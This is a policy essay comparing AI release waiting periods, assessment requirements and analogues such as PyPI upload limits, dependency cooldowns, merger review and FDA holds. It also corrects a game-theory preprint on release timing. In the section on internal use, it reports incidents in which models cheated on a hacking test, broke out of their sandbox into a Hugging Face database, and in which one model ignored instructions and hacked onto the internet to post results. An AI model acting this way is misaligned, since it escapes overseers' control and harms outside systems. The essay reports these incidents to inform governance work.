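Software distributors have had a similar problem. PyPI, the main public index of Python software, used to let a project add files to an old release at any time, so an attacker with stolen credentials could add a malicious file to a version that people had trusted for years. As Help Net Security reported in *PyPI hardens package security with new upload restrictions* (2026), the index now rejects new files for any release older than 14 days. The restriction disrupts few projects. Among the 15,000 most popular packages, PyPI found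 only 56 that had added a file supporting the newest version of Python after more than 14 days. A ban on late changes would disrupt AI developers more if they are still adjusting a model shortly before its launch.

A developer can also avoid the wait by calling a new model a minor upgrade. If a rule covers only models that score at least 5 points above the developer's previous release on some test, four successive upgrades of 4 points each would add 16 points without requiring a wait.

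### Use inside the company

If a rule blocks only release, the developer's staff can use the model throughout the wait, and internal use carries its own risks. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that even storing a powerful model's weights can be unacceptably dangerous, because someone may steal them.

A longer wait before public release would not have prevented either of the two incidents described in Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. In one, versions of GPT-5.6 Sol without guardrails and a more capable unreleased model cheated on a test of hacking skills. They broke out of their isolated environment and into a database belonging to Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. In the other, an unreleased model ignored instructions to keep its benchmark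 results private, hacked its way onto the internet and posted them.

The AI Futures Project's *Beware delaying public deployment* warns against delaying a model's public release unless the developer also delays further development and internal deployment. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* similarly doesn't count longer testing before release as a way to slow AI.

A release delay also leaves the public further behind companies' internal models. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton calculated from METR's data that Anthropic's internal models were an average of about 5 points ahead of its public ones on a capability index from late February to late September 2026. He proposes letting developers use only publicly released models for their own research and development, so that any wait before release would delay that research too. But a developer eager to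 use a new model for research would then have another reason to rush its release.

OpenAI now treats internal deployment as a separate stage. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes one safety review before a model moves from isolated research to practical use by employees, and another before it reaches outsiders. OpenAI imposes these approval rules on itself.

### Findings that change nothing

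Testing during a wait makes a model safer only if someone acts on the results. Rodriguez reports that testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether GPT-6 Astra was safe, and that OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez's account is second-hand, and OpenAI had judged its protections sufficient. But if a waiting period had been the only rule, the testers' doubts would not have changed the release date.

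Hatheway (2026) made this objection to the planned US reviews in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, a month before the executive order, writing that reviewing a model "without consequence" is not meaningful oversight. That is slightly too strong, because a finding can matter even where no regulator can act on it. A developer that ignores a written warning may find it harder to defend itself in court if the model later does harm. The effect is weaker for a report like the Astra testers', which expressed uncertainty but identified no fault.

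### Starting the clock with a hash

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 11 November 2026) proposes a waiting period that addresses several of these loopholes. She sets out three choices. The wait can end after a number of days or when the developer meets some condition. It can block release, internal use or the training of later checkpoints. The clock can start with the first checkpoint, the final one or any that is similar enough to the version the developer ends up using. She favours a wait that counts calendar days, blocks internal use and gives every checkpoint its own clock.

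During training, the developer would regularly save a checkpoint and send an auditor its hash, a fingerprint of the exact weights. For the next X days, the developer could test that checkpoint for safety and continue training it, but its staff could not use it for anything else. A legislature would set X, starting at 10 days and possibly rising to 90 for more capable models. Their problems may take longer to appear, for instance when many copies work together, a task runs for a long time or the model has a memory.

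The hash prevents the developer from waiting on one model and using another. If X is 10 and the developer files one checkpoint on day 0 and a further-trained one on day 8, staff can use the first on day 10 but must wait until day 18 for the second. After the first wait, a developer that files a checkpoint every week always has a model to use, but only one filed at least ten days earlier. The rule therefore acts as a constant lag rather than a series of stops. The AI Futures Project has suggested a much longer lag, in which only AI systems trained at least nine months earlier could do or assist AI research, and annawang cites this as related to her own idea.

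She also considered blocking the training of the next checkpoint but decided against it for two reasons. Developers would submit fewer checkpoints for testing if each submission stopped their training. A halt would also create what she calls an algorithmic overhang, presumably meaning that researchers would keep finding better methods during the halt and then apply them all at once.

Her coverage rule makes it harder to avoid the wait through small upgrades. A whole model family is covered as soon as any of its checkpoints is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. In the earlier example, the first 4-point upgrade would still be exempt, but the second would be covered because it would be 8 points above the last model that had waited. A developer that wrongly claimed an exemption would face a penalty, which she does not specify, and a minimum capability level would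 exclude harmless models. Someone still has to define "substantially" and measure the capability gain, and weak elicitation could keep a model's score below the threshold.

The emergency exception lets the auditor release a single checkpoint early, for one incident only, if a harmful model is already causing damage and the developer has just trained a version that could counter it. The legislature or a standards body must then confirm or revoke the permission within a set time. That time would have to be much shorter than X, the ordinary wait, or the wait would end before anyone reviewed the exception.

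Because the rule applies to internal use, the wait is also less likely to overlap with time developers already take. Anthropic let staff use Claude Mythos Preview widely after a 24-hour alignment review, so a ten-day wait could have added about nine days.

Idle waiting is harder to rule out. The proposal calls for X days of safety testing, but with a hash and a calendar an auditor can confirm only that X days have passed. The auditor would also need records of who tested which checkpoint and how. With a 90-day wait and weekly checkpoints, about 13 checkpoints would be waiting at any time, and testers would be tempted to examine a few closely and let the others wait. The central requirement also has no pass mark, so a bad result alone would not stop a checkpoint from being used after day X.

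The permission for safety testing leaves another gap. OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills, and the rule would have allowed that test on day 0. Developers can reduce this danger by isolating their tests better, but a waiting period doesn't require them to. Still, her exemption is narrower than the one in Anthropic's 14-day trial, which covers safety research in general. Tech Trenches objects that Anthropic decides for itself which work counts as safety research, and that Amodei's essay doesn't mention anyone checking the 14 days or logging which jobs used the new model.

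An auditor with a list of hashes also can't see which weights a company's computers are running. Anthropic and several collaborators have built a prototype that could help by producing a cryptographic proof that a particular model generated a particular reply (Help Net Security, *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, 2026). Each proof adds about 72 times the computation of running the model normally, which is far too much for every reply. If an auditor demanded proofs for one reply in 10,000, chosen at random, the added computation would be around 0.7 per cent. But the proofs cover only replies the auditor knows about, so they can't show that nobody is using an unregistered model on another machine.

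### Waiting while other people look

Programmers have recently argued about whether waiting helps when the people who wait do nothing. Most software relies on packages that other people publish and update. As Nesbitt (2026) explains in *package managers need to cool down*, an attacker who takes over a maintainer's account can publish a malicious version, which automated tools then install in thousands of projects before anyone notices. In November 2025 the programmer William Woodruff proposed "dependency cooldowns", in which users protect themselves by not installing a new version until it has been public for a minimum time, such as seven days.

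His argument rests on how quickly people detect these attacks. Willison (2025), in *We should all be using dependency cooldowns*, wrote that an attack often has only a few hours before someone identifies the bad version and the index removes it. Nesbitt reports that eight of the ten attacks Woodruff examined had a window of less than a week. A seven-day cooldown would have protected users against those eight. However, the sample is small and can include only attacks that somebody eventually caught. No cooldown would protect users from a malicious package that remains unnoticed.

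The next day, insanitybit (2025), in *on dependency cooldowns*, replied that the only true part of Woodruff's claim was that cooldowns are easy, and doubted that they solve the problem of malicious packages. Paterson, in *Dependency cooldowns turn you into a free-rider*, accepts that cooldowns modestly help the individual user but thinks they do so by relying on users without cooldowns to install the bad version, get hacked and raise the alarm. If this is how people discover attacks, cooldowns fail once everyone adopts them, because people would know no more about a malicious version on day 7 than on day 0.

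In a discussion thread that carlana opened under the same title, the original cooldown post's author agreed that users who wait are free-riding, but said they depend on security companies that earn money by finding malware quickly, rather than on victims. Scanning firms had detected recent attacks on the packages Trivy and LiteLLM, and although some users were also hit, the firms hadn't needed those cases to discover the attacks. If he is right, everyone can wait at once, because the firms scan new releases without waiting.

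Both sides accept that somebody has to examine the package during the wait. Paterson proposes a central upload queue, where the index would hold each new version for some days before distributing it. Debian, a free operating system, already makes packages wait two to ten days before they enter its "testing" edition. During the queue, scanners could run, volunteers could try the package and anyone could read a public list of the changes. The project's maintainers would also get a notice, so they could spot a release that none of them had made. An upload queue is more like a waiting period for AI than a cooldown is, because everyone waits and there are no early users whose problems would warn the rest.

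But only people the developer admits can examine an unreleased model, whereas anyone can download a published package and take it apart. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* approves of the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Each assessor gets the access its evaluation needs. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months, longer than even a 90-day wait. OpenAI may remove confidential information from Apollo's reports, including evidence behind a conclusion, but it may not do so simply because a finding is unfavourable.

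The number of teams looking for faults can matter as much as the number of days they have. If each independent team has a 1 per cent chance per day of spotting a given fault, the probability that at least one of n teams spots it within D days is 1 − 0.99^(nD). Forty teams would have a 94 per cent chance of finding it within a week. Four teams would have only a 25 per cent chance, and would need ten weeks to reach 94 per cent.

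A model's faults may be harder to find than malware, even with many assessors. The security company Datadog points out that scanners detect a malicious package only if someone has written rules for the signs an attacker leaves, and that cooldowns do nothing about code that is insecure by accident. Dangerous behaviour in an AI model is usually more like accidentally insecure code, since nobody planted it and there may be no known pattern to search for. A seven-day wait would have stopped eight of Woodruff's ten attacks, but that is a poor guide to how long to wait before releasing an AI model.

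A waiting period helps find faults only if someone looks for them. If nobody tests the model and staff keep using it, the public gets the same model a month later. A wait on internal use, such as annawang's or the one Amodei proposes, would slow self-improvement even without testing, but a wait on release alone would not.

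## Do waiting periods make competing developers finish too early?

In *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, Yijiashun Qi (2026) argues that a mandatory wait not only wastes time but also leads competing developers to stop work on their models sooner, so the public gets less safe ones. The paper is a preprint, posted in March 2026, that has not been peer reviewed and is marked "preliminary and incomplete". It compares four policies and ranks a minimum standard first and a mandatory delay last, below having no rule. The ranking of delays doesn't follow from the paper's own equations. The error concerns whether developers may keep changing a model while they wait.

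### A race between two developers

Two developers start work on the same day. Each model gets better and safer the longer its developer works on it, quickly at first and then more slowly. A better model earns more, but both developers prefer to earn money sooner. Whoever releases first permanently keeps the larger share of the market, however short its lead.

Economists call this a preemption game. Both developers would like to wait, but neither wants to let the other go first. If both plan to release on day 900, one of them gains by releasing on day 899, so the other considers day 898, and so on. The dates stop moving earlier when being first with a crude model earns no more than being second with a good one. Qi adapts the game from Fudenberg and Tirole's *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (1985).

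In the preprint's main example, a model that its developer has worked on for time t has quality q(t) = 1 − e^(−gt), which rises from 0 towards 1 at a speed set by g. A developer that releases at time t earns e^(−rt) × q(t) × its market share, where r is the discount rate. The share is a for the first developer, 1 − a for the second, and half each if they release together. Each release also does harm of (1 − q)^2, which the developers ignore. Welfare counts this harm with weight L, so if both release at time t, it is

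2e^(−rt) × [q/2 − L(1 − q)^2].

Qi sets a = 0.7, g = 1, r = 0.1 and L = 1. These numbers are illustrative, not estimates. If r means 10 per cent a year, time is measured in years.

A developer that has already lost the race releases when further improvement no longer makes up for the delay, which is at t = ln 11, or about 2.40. By then e^(−rt) × q(t) is 0.715, and the developer's 30 per cent share of it is 0.215. The first developer earns 0.7 × e^(−rt) × q(t), which reaches 0.215 at t = 0.38, or about day 140. Being first earns more than being second only after that day, so the race ends at t = 0.38, when quality is only 0.32. Welfare would be highest at t = 2.64, when quality is 0.93. By the preprint's figures, welfare is −0.587 in the race and 0.705 at the optimum.

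The result depends heavily on a, the advantage of being first. In the same equation, lowering a from 0.7 to 0.6 moves the release to 0.72, and raising it to 0.8 moves the release to 0.20. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, list several reasons an early lead might last. Users' data improves the model, a better model helps its developer build the next one, and customers find it hard to switch. They also cite research suggesting that the data advantage may be weaker in some markets.

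Qi's game, however, treats a lead of one day as worth as much as a lead of one year, which seems too strong an assumption. Fudenberg and Tirole found that if the gain from going first is small enough, both firms can wait until a late date that suits them both. This can't happen in Qi's game, because a developer that moves a moment earlier always increases its market share from half to 70 per cent.

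More competitors make the race worse. In Qi's version with several developers, the followers split the remaining 30 per cent, and with three developers the first release comes at about 0.17. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes a similar result from another 2026 model, in which each firm puts more of its effort into speed as others enter.

### The claim about delays

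Now suppose a developer must announce that its model is finished and then wait for a time W before releasing it. Qi assumes that development stops at the announcement, as it does when a drug company submits a drug for review, so the released model has the same quality it had on the day of the announcement.

Qi claims that developers respond by announcing earlier by the length of the wait (W). With a wait of 0.19, or about 70 days, they would announce on day 70 and release on day 140, the same day as without the rule. The model would get half the development time, and its quality would be 0.17 instead of 0.32. Welfare would fall from −0.587 to −1.144. If the wait were 0.38 or longer, they would announce on the first day and release the crudest model possible.

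### Why the wait cancels out

This is where the argument fails. The wait postpones the first developer's earnings by W, which multiplies them by e^(−rW). But the second developer has to wait as well, so its earnings shrink by the same factor. If t is now the day of the announcement, the first developer is indifferent between leading and following when

a × e^(−r(t + W)) × q(t) = (1 − a) × e^(−rW) × 0.715.

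Dividing both sides by e^(−rW) removes the wait and leaves the original equation, whose solution is still 0.38. The preprint's appendix does this division and notes that it gives the original equation, but then concludes that developers announce at 0.38 − W instead of 0.38.

Neither developer would announce on day 70, contrary to Qi's prediction. If both did, each would get half the market with a model of quality 0.17 and earn 0.084. If one instead let its rival go ahead and finished its own model properly, it would earn 0.211, even after its own 70-day wait. Even a developer that announced alone on day 70 would earn only 0.118.

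So under this rule developers announce on day 140 and release on day 210. Quality is still 0.32. Welfare is about −0.576, slightly better than without the rule, but only because a release that does more harm than good comes 70 days later.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2025) describes a similar cancellation. The harm from a catastrophe falls on both competitors, so it drops out of the decision about when to move and, worryingly, even a very large shared danger doesn't slow the race. The cancellation is reassuring for waiting periods, because a wait that both developers share doesn't speed the race up.

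Another problem with the welfare figures is that Qi has both developers releasing at 0.38. Each would then earn 0.153, less than the 0.215 it could earn by holding back. In the usual solution, only one goes first. *Quick or Persistent?* (2015), a paper on a related investment game, gives each firm an even chance of being the leader when leading and following earn the same. If one developer releases at 0.38 and the other at 2.40, the preprint's welfare formula gives about 0.057 without a wait and 0.056 with a frozen wait of 0.19. The wait then slightly lowers welfare because it postpones a small net benefit, but this effect is tiny compared with the fall to −1.144.

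The table keeps to Qi's assumption that both developers release together, so that its figures are comparable with the preprint's.

| Rule | Clock starts | Release | Quality at release | Welfare |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No rule | – | 0.38 | 0.32 | −0.587 |
| Wait of 0.19, model frozen, as Qi claims | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.17 | −1.144 |
| Wait of 0.19, model frozen, corrected | 0.38 | 0.58 | 0.32 | −0.576 |
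| Wait of 0.19, development continues | 0.19 or earlier | 0.38 | 0.32 | −0.587 |
| Wait of 2.64, development continues | 0 | 2.64 | 0.93 | 0.705 |
| Minimum quality of 0.93 | – | 2.64 | 0.93 | 0.705 |

### If development continues during the wait

Qi accepts that the claim depends on the freeze, and argues that if developers could keep improving their models during the wait, they would release W later and the models would be better. That doesn't follow either, because announcing early would then have no disadvantage, and a developer could start the wait well before its model was ready. With a wait of 0.19 years, it could announce by day 70, keep working and release on day 140, as it would have done without a rule. Any wait shorter than 0.38 years fits within the time the developer was going to take anyway.

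So Qi has the two cases reversed. Developers start the waiting period earlier when they may keep working on the model during it, and release later when they may not. In either case, a short wait does not change the quality of what they release.

A longer wait without a freeze does change development time. If the wait, W, is longer than 0.38, developers start the clock on their first day of work and can't release until it runs out, so the rule sets a minimum development time. A wait of 2.64 produces the optimum. In this game, such a wait is the same rule as the minimum standard Qi favours in the preprint and describes as "equivalent to a minimum development time".

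That would be hard to copy in practice. Real development has no clear first day, and a developer could start clocks for models it hadn't yet designed. A regulator would have to tie the clock to something that exists, such as a checkpoint whose hash the developer has filed, which would again require some form of freeze.

### What to freeze

A frozen wait can't improve a model in Qi's game, however long it lasts. A wait of 2.26 would move the release to the optimal date of 2.64, but the model's quality would still be 0.32, and welfare would be −0.469. The game also leaves out the main reason for waiting, because nobody tests or learns anything during the wait.

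With real models, testers may find a fault during the wait, and a complete freeze would stop the developer from repairing it. Qi similarly points out, in an extension where progress is partly random, that a developer committed to a frozen model can't respond to later events. This is a sound objection to complete freezes, even though the prediction that developers will announce early is wrong.

Letting development continue without limits has a different drawback, because further training can add dangerous abilities even after the testers have finished. Qi assumes that more development always makes a model less harmful, which may be true of red-teaming and better filters but not of all training.

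A better rule would freeze a model's capabilities and allow repairs, but it is hard to decide when a repair should restart the clock. Suppose a developer finds a fault on day 29 of a 30-day wait and can fix it in a day. If every change starts a new 30-day wait, the developer can release the faulty version on day 30 or the repaired one on day 60, and it has a reason not to look for faults late in the wait. If a repair never restarts the clock, nobody may have time to check whether it created a new problem. The rule could leave the clock running for a narrow repair, provided testers repeat the affected tests, and restart it for any change that makes the model more capable.

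### What could make developers rush after all

The wait cancels out because it applies equally to both developers. Qi's prediction can come true if only one of them has to wait, for example because its rival is abroad and exempt. Suppose the rival will release its model at time 1.5 whatever anyone else does. Without a rule, the first developer could release just before then, with a quality of 0.78. To stay ahead under a frozen wait of 0.5, it has to announce just before time 1.0, when quality is 0.63. The harm from its model, (1 − q)^2, rises from 0.05 to 0.14.

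The developer would rush like this if it had at least 0.38 left for development, and would otherwise let the rival go first. Any fixed date, such as the day a large customer chooses a supplier, could have the same effect.

The rival in this example doesn't react to the developer's announcement. A rival that did could release its own model just before the wait ended. The developer bound by the rule would then lose the race anyway, so it would gain nothing by finishing early. The danger is therefore greatest when the unbound rival keeps to its own schedule or can't see who has started a wait. The danger is smaller when the bound developer has a long lead. If US companies are many months ahead of Chinese ones, a 30-day wait gives them little reason to finish early to stay ahead.

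Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, study a more extreme version of the same worry. In their model, the danger comes from developing AI rather than releasing it, and each of two firms decides when to stop for good. If each can immediately see when the other stops, neither continues development beyond a certain point. But if each thinks it likely enough that the other will never stop, both continue until disaster. Because the model is about ending development, it doesn't show that a 30-day wait would make anyone rush, but it does suggest that a rule works better when competitors can see that it binds all of them.

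A wait could also make being first more valuable. If the first developer to announce could sign up customers while it waited, its share might rise from 70 to 80 per cent. By the same equation, the announcement would then come earlier, at 0.20 instead of 0.38. A regulator could prevent this by keeping announcements confidential or banning advance sales, though confidentiality would also keep competitors from seeing who was complying.

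### Is a minimum standard better?

Qi ranks the minimum standard first partly because the regulator in Qi's analysis knows each AI model's quality exactly. That regulator doesn't need an assessment, so no developer can pass with a shallow one. Real regulators have to rely on test results, which may be wrong.

The standard still helps if tests are somewhat inaccurate. If tests overstated quality by 0.2, a model with a true quality of 0.73 would pass a standard of 0.93. Developers would release at about 1.30, and welfare would be 0.51, far better than with no rule. The tests would have to overstate quality by about 0.6 before the standard stopped making a difference. But developers in a race all gain from lenient tests, so the errors are unlikely to be random. Qi also acknowledges that the EU has struggled to agree on technical standards for AI, and that a standard nobody can define precisely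 may in effect become a delay.

*Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) assumes that nobody knows how much harm an AI model will do and that the regulator can't observe what the developer believes about that harm. In the paper's best policy, the regulator either allows release at once or first requires a trial with a limited number of users, then uses the results to decide whether to allow wider release or withdraw the model. The paper considers only one developer, so it can't show how competition would affect the trial.

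Choi and colleagues model two competing developers, each of which can release its AI model now or test it first and release later. Suppose both systems share the same possible flaw and have a 45 per cent chance of being safe. A developer with the whole market earns 1 in each of two periods if its system is safe and pays 1 in liability if it is unsafe. Whoever releases first keeps 90 per cent of the later market, and tests always find the flaw. If both developers wait and test, each earns 0.225 on average. If only one waits, it earns 0.045 and the one that releases now earns 0.305. So both release now, and each earns only 0.175.

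A waiting period that bound both developers would give each 0.225 and keep the unsafe systems off the market. Choi and colleagues don't examine such a rule. They recommend setting liability at the right level and reducing the advantage of being first, with direct regulation based on risk assessment if those measures aren't enough. Their model also favors waiting periods because it assumes that a developer that waits always tests. When tests are poor and the two systems are very similar, they find the opposite problem: each developer may delay in the hope that the other will release first and reveal whether the technology is safe.

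Evidence from real releases could settle some of this, but there is little so far. Qi predicts that developers in countries with mandatory waits will announce earlier and release worse models than developers elsewhere. Qi suggests testing this in China, where generative AI services have had to pass a security assessment since August 2023, but the preprint does not include this comparison. The comparison would be hard to interpret because China's rule requires approval instead of a fixed wait, and Chinese developers differ from American ones in many other ways, including their access to chips.

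## Rules that combine a finished assessment with a minimum time

A developer can release sooner under a completion rule by cutting its assessment short, and under a waiting period it can release a model that nobody has finished testing. A combined rule can prevent either problem, depending on how the drafter joins the assessment and the wait.

### The later of two dates

The simplest combination forbids release until the assessors have finished and a fixed number of days has passed. If the assessment ends on day T and the wait lasts D days, the earliest release is on day T or day D, whichever is later. In the opening example, assessors finished with models A and C on day 12 and with model B on day 45, and they found a serious fault in C. With a 30-day wait, the developers could release A and C on day 30 and B on day 45.

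Under the minimum wait alone, Model B was released with 15 days of testing left. The combined rule delays its release until testing is finished. Model A's developer gains nothing by rushing the tests, because a 12-day and a 25-day assessment lead to the same release date.

After day 30, though, each further day of testing costs the developer sales. Model B's developer could release 15 days earlier by dropping its slowest tests, so developers are still tempted to skip tests on the models that are hardest to assess. The rule also sets aside no time for anyone to read the results of a long assessment, so Model B's assessors could finish in the morning and its developer could release it that afternoon.

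### A wait after the report

A rule can protect time for reading the assessors' report by starting the waiting period when they file it. With a 14-day wait, the earliest release is on day T + 14, which gives days 26, 59 and 26 if the assessors file as soon as they finish. If the rule also requires the developer to hand over the report, a regulator or an outside expert could study it for two weeks before the model is released. If the report must name the checkpoint it covers, the developer can't complete the wait with an early version and then release a different one.

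However, this rule rewards haste as much as a plain completion rule does, because each day the developer cuts from the assessment brings the release forward by a day. A developer that filed a thin report on day 3 could release on day 17. Someone therefore needs the power to reject an incomplete report and restart the clock. The rule is also strict for model B, which must wait another two weeks after 45 days of testing and a clean result.

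A drafter could protect both testing and reading time by barring release until day 30 or 14 days after the report, whichever is later. The earliest release dates would then be days 30, 59 and 30.

### What happens to model C

None of these versions stops model C from reaching the public with its fault. A combined rule can do so if it requires approval instead of completion. The developer must then wait until day 30 or until a judge accepts the results, whichever is later. As in the opening table, we assume that the judge is correct and decides at once.

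| Earliest day of release | Model A: clean on day 12 | Model B: clean on day 45 | Model C: serious finding on day 12, repaired and retested by day 42 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Later of completion and 30 days | 30 | 45 | 30 |
| 14 days after the report | 26 | 59 | 26 |
| Later of approval and 30 days | 30 | 45 | 42 |

When the rules require only that an assessment be finished, model C's assessment is complete on day 12 whatever the assessors find. Its developer can release the model 12 days before the repair is ready under one rule and 16 days before under the other. A longer wait doesn't solve this. A 30-day wait after the report would end on day 42, when the repair happens to be ready, but the developer could still release the unrepaired version. A rule keeps the fault off the market only if it also requires someone to accept the results before release.

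Compared with approval alone, adding the 30-day minimum delays model A by 18 days and changes nothing for the other two. The delay seems worthwhile only if the judge can be wrong. A judge who wrongly cleared model C on day 12 would have 18 days to learn of the mistake and withdraw the approval. The extra time is most useful where the developer is the judge, as in most company frameworks, because employees and outside testers would have time to object before release. But the rule would have to let someone act on their objections.

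### Twenty business days in the European code

A minimum time can also apply to the assessment itself, so that assessors get at least a certain number of days with the model. The best-known example is in Appendix 3.4 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General Purpose AI* (2025). Its wording is weaker than a 20-day requirement, though people often cite it as one.

Companies that sign the code promise to give their evaluation teams enough time to design or adapt their tests, debug them, run them and analyse the results. How much time is enough depends on the risk and the test method, including how new the method is. The code gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period that is "appropriate" for most systemic risks and evaluation methods.

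Signatories must therefore give appropriate time, and 20 business days is an example. A signatory could argue that 12 days was enough for a familiar test, while even 20 days might be too few for a completely new one. The code is also voluntary, as CSET points out, although the European Commission wrote it to help companies comply with binding law. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) at one point describes the 20 days as something the code "requires", which goes further than the text.

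The time applies to a company's own evaluation teams as well as to outsiders. Under Appendix 3.5, with two exceptions, signatories will also have qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model and will give them adequate time to do so.

One exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" relative to a reference model. The reference must have been on the market before the code appeared or have gone through the full risk assessment, and the company must know it well. The new model qualifies if the company foresees no materially different way for it to cause the harm in question, if it scores no higher than the reference on relevant light-weight benchmarks (apart from a negligible margin or small gains that don't materially raise the risk), and if no known difference between the two models would make it materially riskier. The company must also leave a safety margin for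 measurement errors. This exception is sensible for small updates, but a company that elicits a model's abilities poorly will get low scores, which help the model qualify. To prevent this, the code requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation in model evaluations.

The other exception applies if the company can't find qualified evaluators. It has to start looking early, for instance with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and then treat the missing outside tests as extra uncertainty when it judges the risk. The appendices also use 20 business days as the time for testing.

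Appendix 3.4 leaves open when the evaluation time starts. The time has to cover test design, and evaluators can do some of that before they have the model, so a developer could count two weeks of preparation and hand the model over for the last two. METR's work on GPT-5 shows that the method of counting can matter. METR got access 20 business days before the release, which would just match the example in the code, but its evaluation took only three weeks. miclchen adds that it is unclear whether METR's access lasted until release day.

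If a binding version of the rule started the clock at handover, 20 business days would be 28 calendar days, assuming no holidays. With handover on day 0, the earliest release dates for models A, B and C would be days 28, 45 and 28. A developer that gave evaluators model A on day 10 couldn't release it before day 38. The advantage over a general 30-day wait is that late handover delays release, whereas under the general wait a developer can hand the model over as late as day 23 without any delay. But starting the clock at handover encourages developers to hand over early checkpoints, and Charnock and colleagues warn that a model may change so much during the 20 days that the version evaluators test is too different from the one the public gets. As before, evaluators could repeat key tests on the final version.

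### What evaluators ask for

Evaluators have written their own standard, AEF-1, which uses the same number. It comes from the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of independent evaluation organisations whose launch Transluce announced in *AI Evaluator Forum*. The standard's first author, Conrad Stosz, is a former acting director of CAISI, the US government's testing centre. According to Charnock and colleagues, AEF-1 sets out "minimum operating conditions" for outside evaluations, including enough technical access to examine the features being tested.

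AEF-1, as miclchen quotes it, states that at least 20 business days are "often necessary" for all the stages of an evaluation when assessors examine "substantially novel systems". "Necessary" is stronger than the European code's "appropriate", but AEF-1 qualifies it with "often" and limits it to substantially novel systems, whereas the code's example applies to most risks and methods. Neither document's sentence forbids a release before 20 business days have passed.

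Charnock and colleagues argue that in one to three weeks, evaluators can find obvious weaknesses with public benchmarks and basic prompting, but usually need more time to invent tests, build their own scaffolds or repeat tests that failed. They support this mainly with evaluators' own statements about the limits of their work. This evidence is reasonable, but it doesn't compare short and long evaluations of the same model. They also assume that the number of evaluators stays the same, so more days mean more hours of expert work. A team that spread one week of work over four weeks would meet a minimum time without learning more.

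Most documented testing periods since the code appeared have been shorter than four weeks. According to miclchen, METR had two weeks for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in November 2025, and SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, had eight days for GPT-5.5 in April 2026. CAISI had one week for Claude Opus 4.6. These figures suggest that an example in an appendix has not made four weeks the norm. They don't prove that anyone broke a promise, because the companies' own teams may have had much longer and the code allows shorter periods where appropriate.

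A minimum number of days is also of little use if evaluators spend them waiting for access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) recommends that developers and evaluators settle access, security, independence and legal protection in an agreement, but notes that it may be hard to foresee every form of access an evaluator will need. If evaluators discover in week two that they need a version without safeguards, and the developer takes a week to supply it, a minimum of 20 working days effectively becomes 15. The rule could pause the count until the developer supplies what the evaluators reasonably request. US merger law has used a similar mechanism for decades.

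### Merger review: a clock that evidence restarts

Letting the reviewer extend the wait for a stated reason avoids holding every model for as long as the hardest one needs. Amodei's proposed speed limit, which an agency could extend, works this way. Suppose a rule requires a finished assessment and a 30-day wait, which the reviewer can extend if it finds a serious fault. With a competent reviewer, the models would be released on days 30, 45 and 42, the same as under approval with a 30-day minimum. If the reviewer never acted, they would be released on days 30, 45 and 30, because release is the default when the wait expires.

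The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 applies roughly this kind of rule to large mergers. The companies notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, then have to wait 30 days before completing the deal. For most deals, the 30 days start only when both sides have submitted complete forms. The wait is shorter for some deals, such as cash tender offers, and the agencies can end it early if they see no problem.

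If the agency reviewing the deal has concerns, it can issue a "second request" for documents and data before the 30 days run out. The companies then can't complete the merger until 30 days after both have substantially complied. If they comply on day 150, the wait ends on day 180. The law sets no deadline for complying, but the longer the companies take, the longer they have to wait to merge. This fixes a weakness of the 30-day review windows discussed earlier, under which a developer that answers questions slowly uses up the reviewer's time.

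The companies don't need the agency's approval to merge. If the agency still objects when the second 30 days end, it has to ask a court to stop the deal. Otherwise, the companies may go ahead. Under a similar rule for AI, a reviewer who found model C's fault would have to persuade a judge within a month. The agency can also challenge a merger after completion, and although undoing one years later is difficult, a company can still sell a factory or be split up. This remedy wouldn't work for a model whose weights thousands of people had already downloaded, because nobody could recall them.

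If the agency still has questions near the end of the first 30 days of a merger review, the buyer can withdraw its notification and file again, which starts a new 30-day period. Under the FTC's premerger rules, it can do this once without paying a second fee if it refiles within two business days and the deal hasn't materially changed. The companies hope to avoid a second request, which can take many months and cost millions of dollars to answer. Refiling is a fairly benign way of gaming the deadline, because both sides usually prefer it to a second request and it extends the review to about 60 days only for hard cases.

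An AI developer could also withdraw a file to stop evaluators from reporting a fault. It could then choose a checkpoint that did better on the same tests and submit that one to different evaluators. A rule that allows withdrawal should therefore require that the earlier findings stay on record and go to whoever reviews the new file.

In the other stage of merger review, both companies and agencies can apply pressure. Companies can produce millions of pages, certify that they have substantially complied, and leave the agency 30 days to read them. Agencies protect themselves through timing agreements, in which companies promise not to close the deal for a longer period after compliance, typically 60 to 90 days. These promises are voluntary, but a company that refuses may face a lawsuit before it can make its case. The statutory period is therefore only a starting point for negotiation, as OpenAI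 also found when the US government asked it to limit GPT-5.6.

### Drug trials: thirty days unless someone objects

The FDA uses a simpler version before a company first gives an experimental drug to people in the United States. The company submits an investigational new drug application, which includes the results of animal and laboratory studies, the plan for the trial and information on how it makes the drug. Under FDA regulations, the trial may begin 30 days after the agency receives the application, or earlier with its permission, unless the agency imposes a "clinical hold".

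Under the regulations, grounds for a hold on a first trial in people include an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury, unqualified investigators, a misleading guide for those investigators, and too little information to judge the risks. The last ground matters most for combined rules because it lets the FDA stop a trial over an inadequate assessment. The FDA only has to show that the company hasn't provided enough evidence to tell whether the drug is dangerous.

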